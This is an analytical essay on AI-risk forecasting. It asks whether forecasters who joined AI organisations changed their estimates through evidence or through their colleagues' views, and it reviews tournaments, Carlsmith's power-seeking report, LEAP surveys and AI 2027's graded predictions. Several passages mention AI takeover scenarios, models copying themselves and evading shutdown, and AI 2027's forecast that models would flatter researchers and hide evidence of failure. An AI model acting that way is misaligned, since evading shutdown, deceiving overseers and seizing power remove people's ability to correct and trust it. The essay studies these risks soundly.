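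So forecasters who don't work in AI can change their minds too much on ordinary political questions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests one reason, which is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The paper found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A new chatbot is fairly weak evidence about whether AI will take over by 2100, so a forecaster could overreact to a series of new chatbots without any pressure from colleagues.

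### Why the test can't settle the movers' cases

These forecasters have published too few probabilities for Augenblick and Rabin's main test. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only on data with a total movement of at least 3, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. A jump from 5% to 35% contributes 0.09, so it would take 34 such jumps to reach 3. Lifland's rise from 30% to 40% contributes 0.01.

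Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because many of them have read the same arguments, and two people persuaded by the same document count for little more than one observation. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, and a later addition covers 21 superforecasters who also assessed it.

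The questions also change, so a careless calculation would count Lifland's 35% and 50% from September 2022 as a 15-point rise.

Passing the test wouldn't show that a forecaster was right, or even well informed. The equality still holds for someone who ignores a source of evidence, such as the arguments of AI risk critics, as long as they respond properly to the rest.

The fullest record, the log kept by the AI Futures Project, consists of median years, and the rule doesn't directly apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and will soon learn which is right. Their median is 2030 now and will become whichever year is right, so its expected future value is 2042. They can therefore foresee an average move of 12 years later without having made any mistake. If the two probabilities were swapped, they could foresee an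 average move of 12 years earlier. The rule does apply to the mean date, which in the first case is 2042 before the news and has an expected value of 2042 after it, but forecasters rarely publish their means.

The rule does apply to the chance that AGI arrives by a fixed date. In September 2022, Lifland gave a 9% chance of AGI before 2030. In November 2026, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. The definitions differ, and the later forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. Ignoring those differences, a consistent forecaster who started at 9% had at most a 26% chance of ever reaching 35%, and at most a 14% chance of reaching 65%. Even a change this large isn't improbable enough to show that something besides evidence moved his estimate.

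### What reversals indicate

A couple of reversals, like those in Lifland's timelines since April 2025, are normal for someone following mixed evidence. The direction of a consistent forecaster's last change doesn't predict the average size or direction of the next one.

Repeated large reversals in a probability are harder to justify. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* considered someone whose estimate goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance of happening and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of the whole sequence is less than half a percent. Carlsmith says his own worry varies from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and sometimes the argument for disaster sounds too specific to believe. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a published estimate may depend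 partly on the day the forecaster wrote it down.

No comparable limit applies to date estimates unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain they are. Augenblick and Rabin point out that an expected value that keeps jumping between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the outcome could only be 0 or 1, but could be routine if outcomes ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. In August 2026, Lifland's 10th and 90th percentile dates for an automated coder were 43 years apart. The shifts of two to four years in his AGI median during 2025 are small compared with that range.

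His reversals count against the idea that each extra year in the field pushes a forecaster's dates earlier. But his colleagues may still have influenced him, since some of them moved their dates later at the same time.

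## Do the arguments persuade strong forecasters who do not join the field?

If studying the case for AI risk is enough to raise a good forecaster's estimate, it should also raise the estimates of forecasters who keep their old jobs and colleagues. In 2023, two research projects came close to testing this by having superforecasters study the case in depth. The median risk estimate was 1% at the end of one project and 0.12% among the sceptics at the end of the other. The projects defined the catastrophe differently, but both figures are far below Lifland's 30% or more.

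### Good Judgment's reviewers

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report at the request of the company Good Judgment. Lifland and the rest of Samotsvety had also discussed the report. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, took over the funding after FTX collapsed. A public spreadsheet labels some reviewers AI experts and others non-experts, but the medians in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) combine the two groups.

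The reviewers first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other. Other superforecasters also added their own forecasts. In May 2023, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of changes. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's answers from 2021 and Lifland's from his September 2022 review, all for 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
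|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced power-seeking systems become feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build than superficially attractive ones | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
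| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 30% |

The probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42% for the superforecasters, 44% for Lifland and 21% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters thought it about as likely as Lifland did that powerful AI is coming, that people will want to deploy it and that making it safe will be hard, all together. But the last three steps multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 68% for Lifland. The superforecasters thought that AI probably wouldn't do a trillion dollars of damage, and that humanity would almost certainly recover if it did.

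The gap on the final step matters less. Carlsmith thinks whether a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would only raise the product of their six medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Their overall estimate is higher than that product because it is the median of their estimates for the whole chain.

They were more worried about the longer term. They estimated a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety's estimate was 38% if AGI arrived by 2070, though that covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI.

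Carlsmith's figures show that strong forecasters can study his report and still end up at 1%, whereas almost everyone in Samotsvety gave at least 5%. He quotes no estimates from before the superforecasters read the report, so we can't tell how far it moved them. Estimates from the twelve other people whose reviews he published, including Lifland, ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Because readers of the same report disagreed this much, the report alone can't explain anyone's estimate.

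Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his own view. Higher numbers from the forecasters would have made him more confident, so the rule on expected evidence required this change. But he found little in the forecasters' written arguments to persuade him, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He also suspected that much of a good forecaster's skill lies in judging how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about. If he is right, a forecaster could improve an estimate without being able to say exactly why, which may make learning hard to recognise.

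### Eighty hours of argument

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended with a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI, and some readers thought they hadn't had time to absorb the arguments for a higher risk. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many participants had barely met the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their part of the tournament.

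The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to address this complaint. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in the field, who had all put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited a concerned group of 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the names for this group came from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. The group included AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and several members had strong public forecasting records.

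The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them attended three one-hour sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. Between calls, they argued on a forum.

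| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

These estimates are for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Lifland's 35%.

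Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Six of the concerned forecasters lowered theirs and none raised them, so the overall shift was towards less concern. But few of those six changed their minds because of the sceptics' arguments. Three cited governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, and one of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. Another of the six had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

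Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader pointed out one notable gap in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

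That omission matters because the two sides were multiplying probabilities for opposite outcomes. A concerned participant whom the researchers call Teshi explained that the sceptics got a low risk by multiplying the probabilities of the events needed for extinction, while Teshi's side got a high risk by multiplying those of the events needed for survival. The bias that Soares saw in multiplying many steps would make the sceptics' risk estimate too low and the concerned side's too high.

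The two groups were also closer on some questions than on their headline estimates. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

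### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might narrow the gap by 2030. For the best questions, participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

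Rosenberg and colleagues measured the effect using a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Answering the best near-term question would therefore reduce the disagreement by only about 5% on average, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if METR didn't find the abilities.

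For each side, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to give AI extinction at least a 5% chance. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in response to the alignment researchers.

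The researchers favour the explanation that people expect those whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only when important new evidence appears. That would be sensible, but it shows how much both groups rely on their own side to judge what counts as evidence. Forecasters who never join an AI organisation also have colleagues, and absorbing their colleagues' views could keep their estimates low, just as it could raise the estimates of those who do join.

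The sceptics also said they would respond to evidence of new technology capable of killing everyone, or of AI seeking power in the real world. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment and war between major powers. But people don't always predict their own reactions well. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because of political attention to AI. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After they spent about an hour on a fuller version of the question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such incidents.

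### Were these the wrong sceptics?

Selection could explain part of the result, since the organisers chose the sceptics for their low estimates. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, one participant argued that failing to persuade such a group is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament replied that its superforecasters were closer to a random group, and that more argument hadn't persuaded most of them either. One of the two experts on the sceptics' side added that the sceptics could easily have raised their estimates by a few points if closer study had exposed flaws in their reasoning.

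The sceptics' own estimates also implied that their views would probably change little. By the p/q limit, a consistent forecaster at 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. But someone who thinks careful study usually leads able people to estimates of 20% or 35% would have expected nearly all the sceptics to raise theirs a lot, and none did.

It is also unclear how much the sceptics' forecasting records should count. The same superforecaster argued that a long, informal argument that fails to persuade careful outsiders is probably weaker than its supporters think. The superforecaster added that these outsiders had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas AI safety researchers, if they are right, may be among the most important people in history. Another commenter replied that the sceptics had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and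 several of the concerned participants had records as good or better.

### Weeks of reading and years of work

Eighty hours is two weeks of full-time work, compared with about 2,000 hours in a year. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding of an argument than being able to summarise it, and that it could take longer to reach. People who work on AI every day also see new results as they appear and get used to thinking about systems more capable than themselves.

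Lifland reached his 35% estimate after about 30 hours of discussion, plus reading. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and stayed near 0.1%. Time spent therefore can't fully explain the difference, though Lifland already had a background in AI. The sceptics had also already taken part in the 2022 tournament, so their starting estimates don't show what they thought before they encountered the arguments.

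A more recent survey suggests that first exposure to the arguments may matter most. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction, then took questions from Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and from the audience. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment and six lowered them.

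| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An hour of argument therefore moved newcomers more than 80 hours moved the sceptical superforecasters. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already 50.5% when they arrived. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Those who knew the arguments well didn't arrive with clearly higher estimates than those who knew them slightly. This is slight evidence against the idea that long familiarity steadily increases worry, but it isn't conclusive because the audience was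 self-selected.

Supporters of the longer view also say that the sceptics' own habits may fail for a technology with no close precedent. Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and to expect the world to change slowly. This works well on elections and wars. The concerned group used a base rate too, pointing out that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. The two sides disagreed about which past cases resemble advanced AI, and no forecasting record shows who is better at choosing them.

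Superforecasters also know each other's opinions unusually well. For dates after 2030, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters did better than experts at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. This may be because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scoring rule gave people a reason to pay attention to the group's opinion, though knowing that opinion isn't the same as copying it.

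Critics of the long-exposure argument reply that if a view takes years among believers to acquire, outsiders can't easily tell whether people reached it through evidence or picked it up from those around them. This doesn't show that the view is wrong, since many true things take years to understand. But if those years provide evidence or better arguments, people should be able to write some of them down and at least partly persuade a careful outsider. The 2023 results suggest that the written case for AI risk did little to persuade sceptical superforecasters. They don't show whether a year's work on the subject would have changed those forecasters' minds, or what they would say now, after more than three years of progress in AI.

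### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated either project since, although Rosenberg and colleagues suggested trying again with more time, more background research and meetings in person. Even that wouldn't separate the effect of studying the arguments from the effect of spending time with people who believe them, because participants would do both at once.

Separating the effect of study from the effect of contact with the field would take random assignment. Researchers could recruit superforecasters without regard to their views on AI, record each one's independent impression of the same outcome by the same date, and randomly assign them to three groups for a year. The first group would carry on as before, the second would be paid to study AI risk full-time without contact with people in the field, and the third would do the same study at an AI-risk organisation. Comparing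 the first two groups would show the effect of study, and comparing the last two would show what contact adds.

Contact brings new information as well as social pressure, so a difference between the two groups of students wouldn't prove absorption. The forecasters inside the organisation could write down every argument and piece of evidence that had changed their estimates, and the researchers could pass these notes to the isolated group without names. If the isolated group's estimates then changed too, the cause was probably something that anyone could learn. If they didn't, absorption would become more likely, though the notes might miss knowledge that is hard to put into words. A fourth group, placed with people who doubt the risk, would show whether forecasters move towards the views of whichever side they are placed with.

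The experiment would need many forecasters. Suppose individual changes in estimate have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 10)² ≈ 35 forecasters in each group, or 105 for the three main groups. The real number would be higher because forecasters who share an office influence each other, so their changes in estimate aren't independent.

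## Have events since borne out the forecasters who moved?

Without that experiment, only two rougher tests are possible using the record since 2022. The first is accuracy on AI questions that have resolved. If the movers understood something other forecasters missed, people with their outlook should have done better on those questions. The second is whether forecasters who stayed in general forecasting later changed their estimates in the same direction, which would suggest that the movers had just changed theirs earlier.

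### The 2022 tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many questions with much nearer deadlines than 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

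| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Lifland had made the same mistake about MATH and MMLU, but had corrected for it by July 2022. The tournament's superforecasters could revise their answers until the end of October 2022 and still gave these low probabilities.

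The experts' advantage may not reflect a better understanding of AI, because they were also more optimistic about green technology, where optimism was a mistake. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

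The institute also checked whether participants who did well on the short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

### Scores for the movers and their colleagues

Few of the movers have public scores on AI questions. The best source is a survey that AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, reported in its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and their outlook was already close to the movers'. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly, for example through human extinction.

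Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

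The forecasts for AI's abilities were good overall, but even this enthusiastic group expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of that error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year.

Wildeford came 14th, in the top 4%. That is a strong result for a forecaster who moved into AI full-time, but he also won a general forecasting contest in 2025, so it may reflect only his general forecasting skill.

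Lifland has no public rank because he kept his entry anonymous. He explained in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he did this because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Three of his colleagues shared their names. Out of 413 people, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well at predicting that AI would progress fast in hacking and that few Americans would come to see technology as the country's most important problem. These scores matter for judging absorption, because a forecaster should give more weight to colleagues who predict well. But the scores came about two years after Lifland started working with Kokotajlo, so they can't be why Lifland listened to him.

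On the questions about AI's abilities, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, a tiny difference on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and one that could easily be chance. Epoch AI pointed out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, differ over how strongly a high score indicates that AI can do real work.

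### Todd's comparison

The writer Benjamin Todd looked at a longer period and a wider range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

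Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025 more than six months before Todd's forecast. On this benchmark, people who followed AI closely did much better than a broader panel with more recent information.

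The superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

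Todd graded his own forecasts along with other people's and chose which questions to discuss, so his ranking is less reliable than a tournament's. It is also a reason not to give the movers too much credit, because company leaders ranked well, and they have a commercial reason to predict fast progress whether or not they have thought carefully about it. A forecaster who adopted colleagues' bullish views without checking them would also have done well over the same 18 months.

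### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, and its publishers have graded them twice by comparing the actual rate of progress on each measure with the rate in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

Some of that rise may come from a change in method. The August grading left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, can't be observed directly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors called the figure an educated guess and said it was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was helping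 in April 2025.

Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. The scenario was most wrong about public concern, which rose far less than predicted. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that.

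Even if events match *AI 2027*, they may not match Lifland's own forecast. He explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, three years later than in the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, companies would have an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, by mid-2027.

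In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 looked like a better forecast than December 2028, the date from his 2025 model. By November, he and his co-authors expected AI that could replace the best human research team to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the extra time he added because he distrusted his model now looks like the worst part of his 2025 forecast. He too would have underestimated AI, though by less than most forecasters.

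### Did the generalists move too?

LEAP is the best evidence on forecasters who stayed generalists, because it includes superforecasters who answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, as a technology of the decade, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average forecast of people who answered both times.

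| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often thought most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. A drift of low answers back towards the average probably doesn't fully explain this shift, since the public started even lower and hardly moved. But 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more.

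The superforecasters also no longer always expect slower progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

Superforecasters' AGI dates have probably moved earlier since 2022 as well, but by less than a quick comparison suggests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, AGI reaches a 50% chance in the year when it has a 62.5% chance under the assumption (0.5 ÷ 0.8). For the experts, whose median under the assumption was 2050 and whose 75% point was 2065, that year is about 2057. The superforecasters'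 date would also be several years later than 2047. The definitions of AI differ too, so the change could be small.

### No sign of a rise in catastrophe estimates

A larger impact from AI is not necessarily worse. In the same 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have asked LEAP's superforecasters the same catastrophe question twice. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest. It uses the 2022 tournament's definition, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but the forecasters gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. The median expert said 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. An expert's overall estimate should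 lie between their slow and rapid estimates. In 2022, the median AI expert's overall estimate was 12%.

The two panels contained different experts, so the figures don't show that concern has fallen. But they also don't suggest that four years of surprisingly fast progress have made experts much more worried about mass death. Both groups did expect serious accidents. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave a 62% chance.

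Superforecasters have moved closer to the forecasters who went into AI forecasting full-time on how much AI will matter, and probably on when it will arrive. Nobody has published figures showing superforecasters moving towards an estimate like Lifland's 35% chance of AI takeover.

### Earlier, later, earlier again

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for research and forecasting, charts how individual AGI forecasts changed between 2023 and April 2026. The chart covers forecasts by Lifland, Wildeford, Erdil, Besiroglu, academics and company leaders, as well as the combined forecast of Metaculus users. The forecasts are for when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

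Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier, though Besiroglu's moved later. During 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

Pressure from one set of colleagues can't explain why these forecasters' dates kept changing direction at about the same time, because they work for a think tank, a nonprofit and an AI company, and Metaculus users work almost anywhere. News about AI is a simpler explanation, and some of them cited such news. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, Ryan Greenblatt argued that OpenAI seemed to be getting little benefit from larger initial training runs, and calculated that AI was about four years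 from reliably doing month-long tasks. In 2026 he moved the other way, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he now expected faster progress than in 2025. He had found that AI did much better on very large software tasks when given better supporting software.

Forecasters across the whole field could still be absorbing each other's views, because even those in different offices read the same posts, follow the same METR charts and sometimes defer to each other, as Kokotajlo has to Lifland and Greenblatt. FutureSearch's chart is also fairly rough, because it rounds the forecasts to four dates and includes definitions of AGI that are only loosely similar.

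Close study of the *AI 2027* team's models doesn't make every forecaster adopt the team's dates. Before *AI 2027* came out, five FutureSearch forecasters, including Tolga Bilge of Samotsvety, studied Lifland and Kokotajlo's models, which the two had explained to at least one of the five in Berkeley. The five expected a superhuman coder in 2032, later than the *AI 2027* team did, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. The team moved towards that date during 2025, then moved earlier again. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published after that second move, one of the five brought their own date forward by only one year, to 2031.

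Two groups of forecasters can respond to the same news in the same way for years and still keep most of the distance between them. This shared movement helps explain why their forecasts change, but not why they started so far apart. In April 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around mid-2033, more than a decade before the LEAP superforecasters' date.

### One run of events

Most of the AI results since 2022 that favor people who expected fast progress have the same cause, so they aren't separate wins. Companies scaled up language models and trained them to reason, and the models got better at mathematics, programming and hacking at the same time.

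On the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected, they count as roughly one result, and the evidence favours the experts by about 2.8 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

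But AI measures don't always move together. In an earlier Metaculus tournament analysed for Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power. In 2025, the AI Digest respondents were about right on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. A forecaster who was bullish about every measure would have lost points in both cases.

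Being wrong about the speed of AI progress also does not necessarily change a risk estimate much. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, and gave an 80% chance that the necessary technology would be feasible by then. If they became certain that it would be feasible and changed none of their other assumptions, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 1.25%.

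### Have any forecasts about danger resolved?

A few events have borne them out, mostly on what AI could do in the wrong hands. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without human control, and both rises happened. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. That last result involves some judgment, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April and AI Digest had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved.

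*AI 2027* also predicted that models in 2025 would tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few staged tests, hide evidence of failure. But it predicted that no incident in ordinary use would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it identified one possible counterexample, a series of antisemitic posts in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It is unclear how much users provoked Grok. If the posts count, the prediction was too optimistic.

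*AI 2027 tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario and is kept by someone unconnected to the scenario's authors. By spring 2026, 27 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, and 22 were still emerging or couldn't be tested yet. The success rate is therefore 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear status. The tracker's author noticed that predictions about AI's abilities were mostly running late, while those about safety and security were coming true early.

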